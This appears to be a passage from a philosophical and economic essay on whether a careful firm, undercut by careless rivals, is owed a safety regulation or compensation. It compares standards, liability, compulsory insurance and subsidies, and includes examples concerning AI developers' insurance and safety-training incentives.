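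Murphy doesn't seem to have intended anything of the kind. His limit belongs to a principle of beneficence. *Against Collective Consequentialism* (DiGiovanni, 2012) reports his example of a person whom a murderous regime orders to cooperate. On his view, ordinary duties not to harm may leave such a person no permissible choice except to flee or die, even though the regime's crimes are what make refusal so dangerous. Murphy uses the example to show that beneficence is not the only part of morality that can make extreme demands on a person.

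Another reason to treat the two duties differently is that a share of a joint task has a size only because someone has divided up the task, whereas a firm's duty not to injure the people next door would be the same if it had no competitors. The difference is less clear for fishing or emissions. One boat's catch does no damage unless many others fish too, and nobody can tell how much a boat may take without dividing up the total allowable catch. But even in these cases, a country that keeps to its quota while others cheat is doing its own part, though it loses more by doing so. It does more than its part only if it catches less than its quota to make up for the others.

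### How much a duty not to harm can cost

If Murphy's limit doesn't apply, the duty might still have another limit. Morality does not usually require people to ruin themselves to help strangers, but can it require them to accept ruin to avoid harming strangers? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* sets out three answers. Some philosophers think that costs to the agent count against every duty, although duties not to harm are stronger and give way less often. Others think that such costs never count against a duty like the one not to kill. A third group counts them in some cases. For example, they may allow someone to save himself from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards a bystander, but not by throwing the bystander in front of it. Shelly Kagan has challenged philosophers who count these costs against some duties but not others to explain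 the difference.

A firm that skips a precaution foresees the harm but doesn't use anybody as a means, so its costs might count on two of the three views. This would help the firm little. Suppose, with invented weights, that an owner may count his own losses three times over, and that harm he does counts five times as much as harm he fails to prevent. A precaution costs him 6 and prevents a harm of 15. If he were only deciding whether to help, his cost would count as 18 and he could decline. But his own product causes the harm, so the 15 counts as 75. He must take the precaution at a cost of 6, and also at 12, which counts as 36. He could decline only if it cost more than 25. The trolley cases that persuade people to make an exception also involve a threat to the agent's life, whereas the firm's owners stand to lose money.

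A more practical proposal is to cap the firm's required spending at a reasonable amount, say 300 a year. Noggle shows the problem with such caps even for duties to help. If Alice has already given as much as beneficence can require and then passes a child drowning in a shallow pond, a cap would allow her to walk on. A cap on the duty to avoid harming people is worse. With a cap of 300, the firm could fit 50 units and leave the other 50 causing 750 in expected harm. Someone living beside the unfitted units could hardly accept that the firm owed her no protection because it had already spent 300 protecting her neighbours.

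A limit that tightens gradually suits the optional part of the spending better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way to limit beneficence over a lifetime is to require each further sacrifice to do more good relative to its size as past sacrifices mount up. After holding its price at 100 for five years, the firm has given up 800 to keep customers away from its careless rivals. It might then reasonably require each further 160 to prevent more than 450 of harm. It could not apply the same limit to the safety measure itself, because refraining from injuring people for five years doesn't give anyone permission to injure someone.

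The remaining candidate for a limit on the loss is the firm's survival. When the measure costs 12 a unit, the firm loses 200 a year if it charges 100 and fits every unit. A duty not to harm requires the firm to make the product safely or not make it at all, so the firm can fully meet the duty by closing and doesn't have to trade at a loss. The most the owners can lose by meeting this duty is therefore the business and what they have put into it. If they have reserves and keep trading at a loss so that their customers don't go to careless rivals, they are again doing more than avoiding harm, and the arguments about slack apply to the 200 they lose each year.

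Closing a business is still a heavy loss for its owners and workers, even if, as many philosophers suspect, a firm's existence doesn't matter for its own sake. Hughes would nevertheless let an honest business fail before he would let it break a safety law. Whether the owners and workers have a complaint depends on what would happen if every firm complied. Each unit would then cost 102 to make. Suppose customers would pay 112 for it if no careless version were on sale. The business would be worth running, and it fails only because its rivals make the neighbours bear their costs. Its owners and workers have a complaint against those rivals, whether or not that includes a right to reimbursement. If customers would never pay more than 101, the product isn't worth what it costs to make safely. The firm has stayed in business only because people who never agreed to the risk carried it, so its owners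 were not entitled to the income they have lost.

They have no complaint against the neighbours in either case. A firm that can afford to fit only 83 units can truthfully tell the neighbours that they are better off with it than with its careless rivals only if the same people are at risk either way. If the remaining 255 of harm falls on people whom the rivals would not have endangered, the firm is asking them to bear that harm so that it can survive, and they may refuse.

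### Whose money it is

Saying that "the firm" must absorb a loss doesn't specify who ends up with less money. If the firm charges 104 for 70 units, the safety measure costs 420. Customers pay 280 of this through the higher price. The owners pay the other 140 and also lose 300 in profit on the 30 customers who leave. An investor with an equal stake in all five firms doesn't lose the 300, because the rivals now earn it, but someone with all her savings in the firm that pays for safety loses her share of the full 440.

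Workers may have to pay too. If 40 of the original 90 in unit costs goes on wages, the firm could recover the whole 600 by cutting pay by 15%. That can be fair, for example where staff have shared in profits that the firm made by being careless. But owners usually have a weaker claim to protection than workers, because they receive the profits in good years and can spread their money over several firms, while a worker can seldom hold several jobs. And if a firm paid for its neighbours' safety by making its workshops more dangerous, it would only shift the harm from its neighbours to its workers.

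The best-known objection to this is in Milton Friedman's 1970 article in The New York Times. Friedman argued that a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the firm's own interests require is spending other people's money: the shareholders' if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the workers' if wages fall. Such a manager in effect levies a tax and decides how to spend it, though nobody has elected him to do either. The objection is serious when a manager gives the firm's money to a favourite charity, but much weaker when the firm owes the precaution to the people at risk, because the manager is then meeting the firm's obligation rather than making a gift.

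*Why Business Firms Have Moral Obligations to Mitigate Climate Change* (Schwenkenbecher, 2018) collects several replies to Friedman. Robert Frederick argues that business already depends on ordinary morality, because it would be impossible unless most people in it told the truth and kept their promises. Friedman could accept that, since he forbids fraud, but it doesn't follow that a firm must protect outsiders it has made no bargain with. Robert Solomon goes further, holding that business has to give way when its demands conflict with morality or the well-being of society, but a defender of Friedman will ask why the owners should bear the cost. Von Kriegstein would answer that the duty was the owners' to begin with, so a manager who carries it out doesn't wrong them.

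Investors can also learn about the policy before they put in their money. Someone who wants a return of 10% will pay 10,000 for a firm that earns 1,000 a year, but only 4,000 for one that earns 400 because it pays for safety. If she pays 4,000, she gets her 10% and has no complaint. The earlier owners bear the loss, because they sell for less. If she pays 10,000 and learns of the policy afterwards, she loses 6,000. But if the firm was obliged to take the safety measure all along, she paid for profits it had no right to make, and her complaint is against whoever sold her the shares. A firm doesn't gain permission to endanger its neighbours by telling investors that it intends to.

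Some American states let a company register as a public-benefit corporation, with a charter that commits it to a stated public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose alongside the owners' returns. Usually only shareholders can enforce the charter, so it helps managers who want to spend on safety more than it helps people living near firms whose managers don't. It is most useful for spending that the firm doesn't strictly owe, where Friedman's objection is strongest. A manager doesn't need this authority to fit the safety measure, but should have it in the charter, or at least ask the owners, before giving up another 160 a year to keep customers away from careless rivals.

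## Deciding whether the firm is owed a rule

Owners who agree to give up another 160 a year will probably ask why the state lets the other four firms pay nothing. The Staffordshire manufacturers wanted Parliament to bind their competitors for much the same reason. A firm in this position usually argues that its trade needs a rule. It may well be right, but that doesn't mean the state owes the rule to the firm.

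### Three statements about one rule

A cost-levelling rule is a rule by which the state makes a firm's competitors bear a comparable safety cost. In the five-firm industry, it would require all five firms to adopt the measure. The state has a good reason to make this rule because the measure prevents more harm than it costs. The state may also owe the rule to the people at risk, who could then complain if it did nothing. A careful firm that says "we need regulation" often also means that the state owes the rule to the firm and wrongs it by refusing.

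Governments have good reasons to do many things they don't owe to anyone. A standard size of electric plug would save everyone trouble, but a country with three sizes has not wronged its citizens. Safety is different because the people at risk often can't protect themselves. The state forbids a woman who lives beside a dangerous factory from breaking in to switch off the machine, and will send the police if she tries, so it is reasonable to think it owes her some protection in return.

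The careful firm can't simply rely on her claim. Suppose a town owes its schoolchildren a speed limit outside their school. A haulage company whose drivers already slow down there would gain from the limit, because its rivals would lose their advantage in delivery times. The company may campaign for the limit and be disappointed if the town refuses, but only the children would be denied something they were owed.

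A rule can also satisfy the firm without satisfying the people it is meant to protect. The Act of 1864 let children start work in the potteries two years younger than the manufacturers had asked for, so a boy of eight could still complain that it protected him too little. Wedgwood seems to have had less to complain of on its own account, since its competitors now had to follow the same rule.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill calls it undeniable in principle that the state may make employers take sanitary precautions and protect workers in dangerous occupations. But in the same chapter he denies that people who lose in competition have any legal or moral right to be spared the loss. He would have society intervene only if the winner used means that the general interest forbids, and he names fraud, treachery and force. One could add careless production to his list, since it also harms the public.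 Society would then stop careless firms to serve the general interest, not because their competitors had a right to protection.

### Fair play among competitors

The best-known argument for a claim against people who don't do their share comes from H. L. A. Hart. In 1955 he wrote that when people restrict their own liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of Pomona College course notes, explains why this right doesn't depend on a promise. Someone who benefits from other people's restraint without restraining himself has more freedom than they do, and his duty to join in makes their freedom equal again. This argument would help the lone firm, because its rivals have never promised it anything.

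John Rawls named the idea "fair play". *Competition Wrongs* (Cornell, 2020) quotes the conditions he set in 1964. The scheme must be just and must benefit everyone in it. It must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and cooperating must require some sacrifice from each person. It must also be possible to enjoy the benefits without contributing. A person who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme then has a duty to contribute.

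The lone firm's safety spending meets few of these conditions. It protects the firm's neighbours whether or not other firms join in, and it gives the rivals no protection. The rivals do gain if the firm charges 104 and loses customers to them, but they would gain in the same way if its boiler broke down, and nobody would say that this obliged them to take on a similar loss.

It is also doubtful that a scheme exists before there is a law or agreement. Cornell asks whether anyone can free ride on rules that are still unsettled. The lone firm has followed a standard it chose for itself. Even if the standard is excellent, a firm can't create a joint enterprise by acting first and waiting for the others.

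Fair play applies better once several firms have set up a joint effort. Suppose four of the five agree to adopt the measure and publicise it, and buyers come to trust the whole trade so much that every firm can charge 108. The four earn 12 on each unit. The fifth earns 18 because it skips the measure and buyers can't tell it apart from the others. It profits from a reputation that its competitors pay for, so they can fairly ask it to join them.

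Robert Nozick thought that even this kind of complaint was mistaken. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day playing records and telling stories over it. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick denied that you have to give up the day, since people can't place you under an obligation by giving you benefits you never requested. Cornell thinks that you ought to take your turn, at least if you never said you didn't want the broadcasts, but that your neighbours have no right to demand it.

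George Klosko's answer to this objection, as Hughes summarises it, concerns goods that people receive whether they choose to or not. Klosko holds that people must help provide such a good if it is worth the effort, can be presumed to benefit everyone, and has its benefits and burdens fairly shared. Defence against invasion meets these conditions, but broadcast stories presumably don't. A trade's good name is less essential than national defence, but the fifth firm can hardly say it never wanted the reputation, since it charges 8 more per unit because of it.

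Even if the fifth firm owes its competitors a contribution, they still need a reason why the state must collect it. Governments leave many duties of fairness unenforced. If three people in a shared flat do all the washing-up, the fourth is treating them unfairly, but Parliament doesn't owe them a law requiring the fourth to help.

Cornell raises a further difficulty with treating the whole market as the cooperative scheme. Almost everybody helps to keep a market going, so when one firm breaks the market's rules, almost everybody has the same complaint. If Uber ignores the rules, a hamburger restaurant that obeys them has contributed as much to the scheme as a taxi company has. So fair play can't explain why the taxi company has a special grievance, or why the careful firm should have a special claim to a rule.

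### Restraint without assurance

Hobbes's view that nobody has to make himself prey to others may give people a claim on the state, as well as an excuse for not restraining themselves. If the state expects people to show restraint, perhaps it must first make it safe for them to do so.

Kant made a similar argument about possessions. As the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads him, I don't have to keep off your land unless I have some assurance that you will keep off mine. Your word isn't enough, because I would then hold my land only as long as you felt like respecting it. Only a public authority that holds everybody to the same rules can give each of us that assurance.

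The lone firm already has most of this security, since its rivals don't enter its factory or empty its bank account. In Kant's example, two landowners leave each other's property alone, whereas the firm avoids endangering its neighbours, who are no threat to it. The rivals' neighbours are the ones who lack security, because nobody protects them from the rivals' machines. The argument therefore supports a strong claim by those neighbours against the state, but only a weak one by the firm. It is also mainly about property, and few people would say that a duty not to injure someone applies only once there is a guarantee.

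The firm has a stronger claim to a rule if the state itself demanded the restraint. Suppose an inspector orders one firm to adopt the measure and ignores the other four. The state has then put that firm at a disadvantage, and the firm can fairly demand that the state give the others the same order. If the state has said nothing, it has not imposed this burden. The firm's duty to adopt the measure comes from its neighbours' claim to safety, which existed before the government knew about the problem.

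Mill had little sympathy for disappointed competitors, but he saw that people sometimes need the law to assure them that others will act as they do. In his work on political economy, he supposes that factory workers could earn almost as much in nine hours as in ten, provided that all of them cut their hours. A worker who refuses the tenth hour by himself loses his job or a tenth of his wages. If nearly everyone stops at nine, anyone who works ten gets the higher hourly pay and an extra hour's wages. Many would do so, the rest would have to follow, and all would end up working ten hours for no more than they had earned before. A law enforcing the shorter day would let each worker stop at nine hours, as he already wanted to, without losing by it. Mill makes the same point about settlers in a new colony, who would all be better off if none of them took more land than he could farm, though none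 gains by holding back alone.

The potters made nearly the same argument. But Mill's workers want the limit on hours for their own benefit, so the law gives them what they want. A safety rule does the same for firms that would rather all paid than none did, but it overrides the wishes of the rest. Mill also says explicitly that he isn't recommending a law on working hours, only showing that people who object to all interference have overlooked one of its uses. He doesn't say that the workers are entitled to the law, even though they can't get what they want without it.

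In *Regulation Enables*, the philosopher Garrath Williams (2018) argues that regulation can help responsible firms as well as limit them. A fair and properly enforced rule lowers the risk that a responsible firm will lose customers to competitors who push their costs onto others. It also gives the firm a public standard to cite when critics demand more, so that it doesn't have to judge "entirely on its own account" what it owes. If most firms meet the standard, critics and regulators can concentrate on the few that don't, and a firm that wants to exceed it can do so with less fear of losing customers to firms that do far less.

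A public standard would be particularly useful where experts disagree about the risk. The developer whose two advisers disagreed about the chance of disaster has to decide alone whether to delay its model, and either choice will look unreasonable to someone. With a rule, the developer and its rivals would know how much caution the public expected of them, even before anyone knew which adviser was right.

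Williams admits that whether a rule enables a firm or restricts it depends on what the firm wants to do. A firm that already wants to act well gains security, while one that doesn't mostly notices the expense. His argument gives legislators a good reason to stop treating regulation as a pure loss to business. But a rule can enable firms without being owed to them, just as a town that has never built a public library has not necessarily wronged its readers. Williams doesn't claim that firms have a right to regulation.

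### Whether the rivals wrong the firm

The firm might complain more directly that careless rivals take its customers. The usual reply is that the customers were never its own. Cornell quotes Ripstein's examples of people who lose through competition without being wronged. If you build a better mousetrap, I may lose my customers, and if you close your hotel, my restaurant next door may suffer. Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes, where one wins and the others lose but nobody crosses into anyone else's lane. He called such losses "bare competition harm" and thought that no one could lead a life if causing them were forbidden.

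A right to customers would also be too broad. It would let the lone firm complain about a rival that was just as safe and sold for 95 because it was better run.

Yet this reply seems incomplete. A grocer may lose customers to a shop that sells stolen tea. He had no right to those customers, and he deserves no reward for not stealing, but he surely has more to complain about than someone who only reads about the thefts in the newspaper.

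Cornell tries to explain that complaint by arguing that one business can wrong another without violating any right. One of his cases comes from Florida in the 1970s. The Lehigh Corporation, a property broker, paid for potential buyers to visit its land. Leroy Azar, who had once worked there, followed its customers, recognising them by their large envelopes of sales literature, and persuaded them to cancel their contracts and buy from him. Federal law gave them three days to cancel, so Lehigh had no right to keep them. A Florida court still held that Azar had unlawfully interfered with Lehigh's business.

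Cornell argues that society lets competitors harm one another because competition benefits the public. A competitor who causes a loss through conduct that defeats this purpose loses that permission and must answer to whoever bears the loss. He models this on public nuisance, a wrong against the community for which a private person can sue only if it has harmed her in a special way.

The careless rivals fit this description well. They undersell the lone firm by leaving costs on outsiders, which is not one of the reasons for letting firms compete, and the firm has lost money in a way the general public hasn't. Cornell's argument might apply even before any rule exists, since he thinks swimmers who lose to competitors in more buoyant suits can have a real grievance even though nobody has banned the suits yet.

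American judges often say that competition law protects competition and not competitors, which suggests that the law lets a rival sue only because he has an incentive to bring the case. But Cornell points out that the rival controls the lawsuit and that the court measures damages by his own loss, neither of which one would expect if he were only acting for the public. This is fair evidence about the structure of American law but weaker evidence about what competitors morally owe one another, since legislators might have chosen the same arrangement for convenience.

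Even if Cornell is right, the firm's grievance is against its rivals. The state doesn't owe it a rule merely because they have wronged it. His example is POM, a company that accused Coca-Cola of misleading shoppers about how much pomegranate a competing juice contained. POM could complain about its lost sales, but it could not have given Coca-Cola permission to mislead the shoppers. Nor can the careful firm give its rivals permission to endanger their neighbours. Someone who holds a right can usually release others from it. The neighbours might release the rivals by freely accepting the risk in return for something, and the careful firm could then hardly insist on a rule to protect them. So the right seems to belong to the neighbours.

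The firm's sacrifice is a weak basis for claiming that it is owed a rule. If it owed its neighbours the safety measure, then by paying for it the firm has only refrained from wronging them. If it spent more than it owed, nobody asked it to. When you are abroad and your neighbour calls a plumber to stop a flood in your kitchen, he can reasonably send you the bill because there was no time to consult you, but a firm can usually consult the government before it spends.

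A claim based on sacrifice alone would also let private firms choose the law. A baker who closes on Sundays for religious reasons loses trade to bakers who open. If that loss entitled him to a rule, the state would have to close every bakery on Sundays. A firm could likewise adopt a measure that costs 20 and prevents 15 in harm, then insist that its rivals do the same. Legislators have to ask whether a rule is good for the public, and they can't tell that from the fact that a firm has already paid for the measure.

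### What the state does owe a careful firm

The firm has some smaller claims. Once a law requires the measure, the firm can demand that the state enforce it against everyone. The manufacturers who obeyed the Factory Act of 1833 while others broke it therefore had a better case than the potters thirty years later. The state can't catch every offender, but it should try to enforce the law even-handedly. If inspectors use the test results that a careful firm publishes to prosecute it for the faults they find, while firms that never test anything escape, the state is punishing the firm for its candour. Cornell allows that competitors may have a right to compete under the same rules, and thinks they would hold that right primarily against the state.

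The firm is also entitled to a fair hearing. The government should consider its evidence and give reasons if it refuses to act. Anyone may ask for the same, so the firm's sacrifice gives it no extra say in the decision. But the firm knows things that legislators need to know, such as what the safety measure costs and how many customers leave when the price goes up. It may also want a rule that hurts smaller competitors, so officials should check its figures.

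When the state acts, it should not leave the firm worse off for having moved early. Suppose Parliament requires the measure and pays half the cost for firms that have not yet adopted it. The latecomers will make each unit for 93, while the careful firm still pays 96, and the state will have caused that disadvantage. The firm can ask for the same help from now on without asking to be repaid for its past spending. Legislators also have a practical reason to agree, because firms that expect latecomers to be treated better will delay adopting safety measures until a law is in force.

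The firm has a stronger claim when the state itself obstructs the safety measure. If a regulator fixes the price of a unit at 100 and the measure raises its cost to 102, the firm can't recover its costs even from customers who would pay more. The state may raise the price or contribute to the cost, but it can't reasonably demand the measure while forbidding the firm to charge enough to cover it.

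Competition law can also be an obstacle, because it limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Legislators have good reason not to lift these limits for every group of firms that says it can't act alone. Cornell writes that around 2010, several large American publishers objected to Amazon's price of $9.99 for electronic books. A memo at Penguin, one of the publishers, said that no single publisher could respond effectively and that the industry needed a common strategy. Apple offered the publishers contracts that helped them act together, and government experts calculated that the average price of an electronic book rose by 23.9% within a year. An appeals court held in 2015 that Apple had broken the law. The publishers' argument resembled the potters', but acting on it cost the public money. So a firm can ask for a clear way to get a genuine safety agreement approved, and the authorities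 can ask how the agreement would affect prices.

The firm can claim more than this if the government asked it to hold back. Suppose a minister asks it to keep a new product off the market for three months while Parliament considers a law, and the delay costs it 250. If the product already met all the firm's safety obligations, the firm has done the state a favour. The minister owes it a serious attempt to reach a decision within the three months, and perhaps the 250 as well. If the product had a dangerous fault, the firm had to keep it back anyway, so the request changes little.

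### Whether anyone must repay the firm

A claim to reimbursement is separate from a claim to a rule. A rule affects what rivals do in future, whereas reimbursement would cover what the firm has already lost. To judge a claim to reimbursement, we have to divide that loss by cause. In the earlier example, the lone firm charges 100 and earns 400 instead of 1,000, and each firm would have earned 900 if all five had adopted the measure and raised their prices.

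| Part of the firm's loss | Amount a year | Who might owe it |
|---|---|---|
| The expense of safety, which it would bear even if every firm paid | 100 | Nobody |
| The further loss that careless rivals force on it | 340 | The rivals |
| Holding its price at 100 to keep customers away from them | 160 | The rivals, or the state if it asked for this |

The state has a poor reason to repay the first 440. The firm spent that money to meet its own duty to its neighbours, so taxpayers would be paying it not to injure people. They might decide to share the cost for other reasons, such as saving a town's only employer, but the firm could not demand the money as a debt. The remaining 160 protected people from danger that other firms created, which is closer to the state's job. Still, the firm chose to give this help unless the state asked for it or had promised to pay for it.

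The firm has a better case against its rivals. A man who ruins his coat pulling a child out of a pond can reasonably ask the person who pushed her in to pay for it. Likewise, the firm could ask its rivals for the 160 and, on Cornell's view, also for the 340 that their conduct cost it.

The remedy depends on which wrong the rivals have done. If they have been free riding, they should hand over what they gained, but if they have wrongly injured a competitor, they should pay for what it lost. Cornell shows how much the gain and the loss can differ. If a misleading juice label confuses shoppers so much that they buy nothing, the company that printed it gains nothing, but its honest competitor still loses the sales. Similarly, when the lone firm holds its price at 100, it keeps all its customers and its rivals win no sales from it, but their low prices prevent it from charging enough to cover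 the safety measure.

Such claims would be hard to limit. The firm's suppliers may have lost business too. In 2014 the US Supreme Court let a maker of parts for refurbished printer cartridges sue the printer company Lexmark for misleading customers, although the two were not direct competitors. Cornell considers the objection that even the dry cleaner who serves an injured company's staff might then have a case. He would limit claims by asking whether the misconduct caused the loss and whether a court could manage the case. Under the first test, the lone firm would have to prove that its rivals' carelessness, not their better management, kept prices low. It would also be harsh to make rivals pay for past years if nobody could have known at the time that the safety measure was due.

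The people the rivals injure also have a better claim to the rivals' money than the careful firm does. At a price of 100, the four careless firms together earn 4,000 a year and expose outsiders to 6,000 in expected harm. If they compensated everyone they injured, they would on average have nothing left for their competitor. If they had to go on paying for the harm, adopting the measure would be cheaper for them, and the careful firm would lose most of its disadvantage without being paid anything. The careful firm could still ask for the 340 and the 160 for each earlier year, but only after the rivals had paid the people they injured.

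## Choosing a rule that shares the cost without shutting out rivals

Even if legislators owe the careful firm nothing, they may have good reason to make its rivals pay for safety. They could order every firm to adopt the measure, license only firms that pass outside tests, make firms compensate the people they injure, require them to buy insurance, or subsidise the measure. Any of these rules might close the gap of 6 a unit between the careful firm and the other four in the five-firm industry, but in practice some leave much of the gap open, and some also drive out small firms that were never careless.

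### Standards and outside tests

A uniform standard would make all five firms adopt the measure. Their costs would be equal if each firm could adopt it for 6. If it costs 12 in one firm's old factory and 4 in another's new one, the first firm pays 8 more for reasons unrelated to how careful it is. Legislators can reduce this disadvantage by setting a limit on the danger and letting each firm choose how to meet it. Inspection is then harder, because it is easier to check that a machine has a guard than to measure a risk.

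A standard also needs fines large enough to deter violations. A firm that ignores the standard saves 600 a year. If inspectors catch such a firm one year in ten, obeying is cheaper only when the fine exceeds 6,000, or six years' profit. A fine of 3,000 would cost the firm 300 a year on average, leaving it half of what it saved.

Under a licensing rule, a firm may not sell a product until an outside tester has approved it, so a careless firm can't trade for years before anyone notices. Licensing can also impose the same delay on every firm. If every new product has to spend three months in testing, no firm can win customers by skipping the tests. But a tester who depends on the firm for business has a reason to be lenient, as the American emissions garages had when motorists could take their cars elsewhere. The state can avoid this by assigning the testers and paying them from a levy on the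 whole industry.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability lets the firm choose its precautions but makes it pay for the harm it causes. Assume again that the measure removes all the expected harm. If every victim recovers full damages, a careless firm's unit costs 105, with 90 for production and an average of 15 in damages. A careful firm's unit costs 96, which gives it an advantage of 9. Legislators don't need to know what the measure costs.

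Victims often recover much less than their full loss. They may not know what injured them, or they may be unable to prove it or afford a lawyer. If they recover only a third, damages average 5 a unit, a careless unit costs 95, and carelessness is still cheaper. Spending 6 a unit on safety saves a firm money only if victims recover more than 40% of their losses, and spending 12 does so only if they recover more than 80%. Courts could triple each award to make up for the victims who never sue, but they would need to know how many there were.

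Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay even a single award in full. If an accident causes a loss of 15,000 and the firm's assets are worth only 5,000, it can't pay more than about 5 a unit in damages on average, even if every victim sues and wins. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this as the standard case for compulsory insurance. The firm won't buy cover voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. If the state makes it insure for the full 15,000, the insurer charges it 15 for each careless unit before any accident happens, which brings the cost of that unit back to 105.

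This works only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones. If it can't, it has to charge all five the average. With four careless firms and one careful one, the average is 12 a unit, so a unit costs the careful firm 108 and a careless firm 102. The victims are compensated, but the careful firm's costs are still 6 a unit higher than its rivals'. An insurer that can't set an accurate price may still be able to refuse cover to anyone who omits a particular precaution. Trout gives the example of computer crime insurers, which often require customers to use a second proof of identity when logging in.

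Insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else will pay for the accident. Trout finds evidence that insurance has sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse. But it seems to have reduced the harm from large spills and leaking storage tanks, probably because insurers are more careful about losses that could hurt them badly.

He then applies the argument to AI developers, asking which of them could pay damages of 20 billion dollars, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups could not. The largest start-ups have grown much larger since he wrote, which strengthens his conclusion that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He is more worried about the race for customers. Developers have a commercial reason to stop their chatbots inventing facts, because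 customers complain, but they gain little business by reducing the chance of a rare disaster that would mostly hurt outsiders.

Trout compares two ways of making AI developers insure. The first is to require a wide range of companies to carry about 100 million dollars of cover, and to let insurers exclude the worst disasters. He expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude those disasters and the biggest companies would use subsidiaries that insure only their own parent and have little reason to press it to be careful. He prefers to require the few developers with the most advanced models to carry at least 2 billion dollars of cover, for named catastrophes only. He would forbid them to insure themselves through subsidiaries, because otherwise the largest would do so and leave smaller developers to look for cover that hardly any insurer would sell. Instead, the developers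 would set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear power companies did. If they failed to agree, the state would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly.

The price of compulsory insurance could keep small developers out. Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost between 6% and 10% of the amount insured. Cover of $300 million would then cost between $18 million and $30 million, and one of the start-ups he lists earned less than $10 million a year. He suggests tying the required cover to the size of a developer's operations. Two critics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, doubt that insurers can tell how risky one AI developer is compared with another. Trout replies that even crude premiums based on size would discourage developers from releasing too much too fast. He may be right, but such premiums would charge a careful developer as much as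 a careless one of the same size. Trout also works for a company in the AI insurance business. He states that it didn't fund the study, but readers may still want to check his case for compulsory insurance carefully.

### Subsidies and the AI supply chain

If the state pays firms 6 for each unit they make with the measure, a unit costs them 90 whether or not they use it, and a slightly larger payment would persuade every firm to adopt it. Prices would stay at 100. Subsidizing the whole industry would cost 3,000 a year and prevent 7,500 in harm. Even if collecting each dollar of tax cost another 50 cents, the total would be 4,500, still less than the harm prevented. The objection to repaying the careful firm applies here too, since taxpayers would be paying firms not to injure people. A firm that expects a subsidy also has a reason to exaggerate what the measure costs.

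| Rule | Cost of a careless unit | Cost of a careful unit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90 | 96 |
| Standard, with a one in ten chance of a fine of 3,000 | 93 | 96 |
| Liability, if victims recover everything | 105 | 96 |
| Liability, if victims recover a third | 95 | 96 |
| Insurance, if the insurer can see who is careful | 105 | 96 |
| Insurance, if everyone pays the same premium | 102 | 108 |
| Subsidy of 6 a unit | 90 | 90 |

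The case for a subsidy is stronger for safety research, because a firm that discovers a better method can rarely stop its rivals from copying it. Trout thinks AI developers do too little of this research, partly for this reason.

Several of these rules appear in a mathematical model by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One company provides an AI model, and several competing firms build products on it, as travel agencies might build a chatbot to answer their customers. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. A firm's cost per unit is

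c = a + b / n^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the size of the penalty for accidents and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents. A firm that has to top up the provider's training then chooses

n = √(Ab / λ)

where *A* is how much its profit suffers when its costs rise and λ is the price of data. Quadrupling the penalty therefore doubles the amount of safety training, and so would a subsidy that cut the price of data to a quarter.

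In this model, the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little, because it negotiates a fee with each firm separately and captures only part of the benefit of a safer model. The firms together would pay for more safety, but no single deal produces it. A minimum standard or a larger fine increases safety but cuts profits, and Tsoy warns that too strict a rule could make the firms give up the model or the provider leave the market. If legislators moved part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, only the fee would change, because the provider would charge the firms for it. The total amount of liability therefore matters more than how it is divided between the provider and the firms.

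Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition makes the competing firms spend more because they lose money or reputation when their products cause accidents. The neighbours of the five firms can't punish a firm by shopping elsewhere, so the finding gives little reason to think competition would protect them.

### When a rule costs small firms more

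A rule can level costs among large firms and still be too expensive for a small one. Suppose that, besides the 6 a unit, each firm must spend 300 a year on tests and paperwork, whatever its size. A firm selling 100 units spends 9,600 on making them and 300 on compliance, so it needs a price of 109 to keep earning 1,000. A new firm selling 20 units would have earned 200 before the rule. At a price of 109, it takes in 2,180, spends 1,920 on its units and 300 on compliance, and loses 40. It would have to sell at least 24 units to make a profit.

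If the new firm closes and its 20 customers split equally among the five large firms, each large firm sells 104 units and earns 1,052, which is more than it earned before anyone paid for safety.

The extra 300 may still be worth spending. Without outside tests, two of the five large firms might ignore the standard and cause 3,000 in harm, while testing all five costs 1,500. A fee of 3.50 a unit, instead of a flat charge, would raise enough to test all six firms. At a price of 109, the new firm would earn 190 and each large firm 950. Alternatively, the state could excuse small firms from some of the paperwork. Excusing them from the safety measure itself would be a mistake, because the new firm's 20 units would then cause 300 in expected harm, and a large firm could avoid the rule by splitting into five small ones.

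### Firms that profit from regulation

Large firms noticed these effects long before anybody regulated AI. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named the strategy of raising rivals' costs in their 1983 paper of that name. A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises the market price by more. In the example, the rule adds 9 to a large firm's cost per unit and 21 to the new firm's, because the new firm has to spread its 300 over only 20 units. In a price war, the large firm would have to sell at low prices until its rival gave up. With a rule like this one, it can profit at once, and may do so even if the rival survives, because the rival has to charge more.

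In the same year Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked as a regulator, described the alliances behind some of these rules in an article called *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists, who disapprove of drinking, argue publicly on moral grounds for a ban on shops selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell it illegally, want the same ban because it closes their competitors one day a week.

Even a fair standard would raise the lone firm's profit from 400 to 1,000. This only restores what the firm would have earned if no rival had undercut it by being careless, though critics may say it wanted the rule for the money. Legislators should be more suspicious of profit beyond that, such as the further 52 each large firm earns when the new firm closes.

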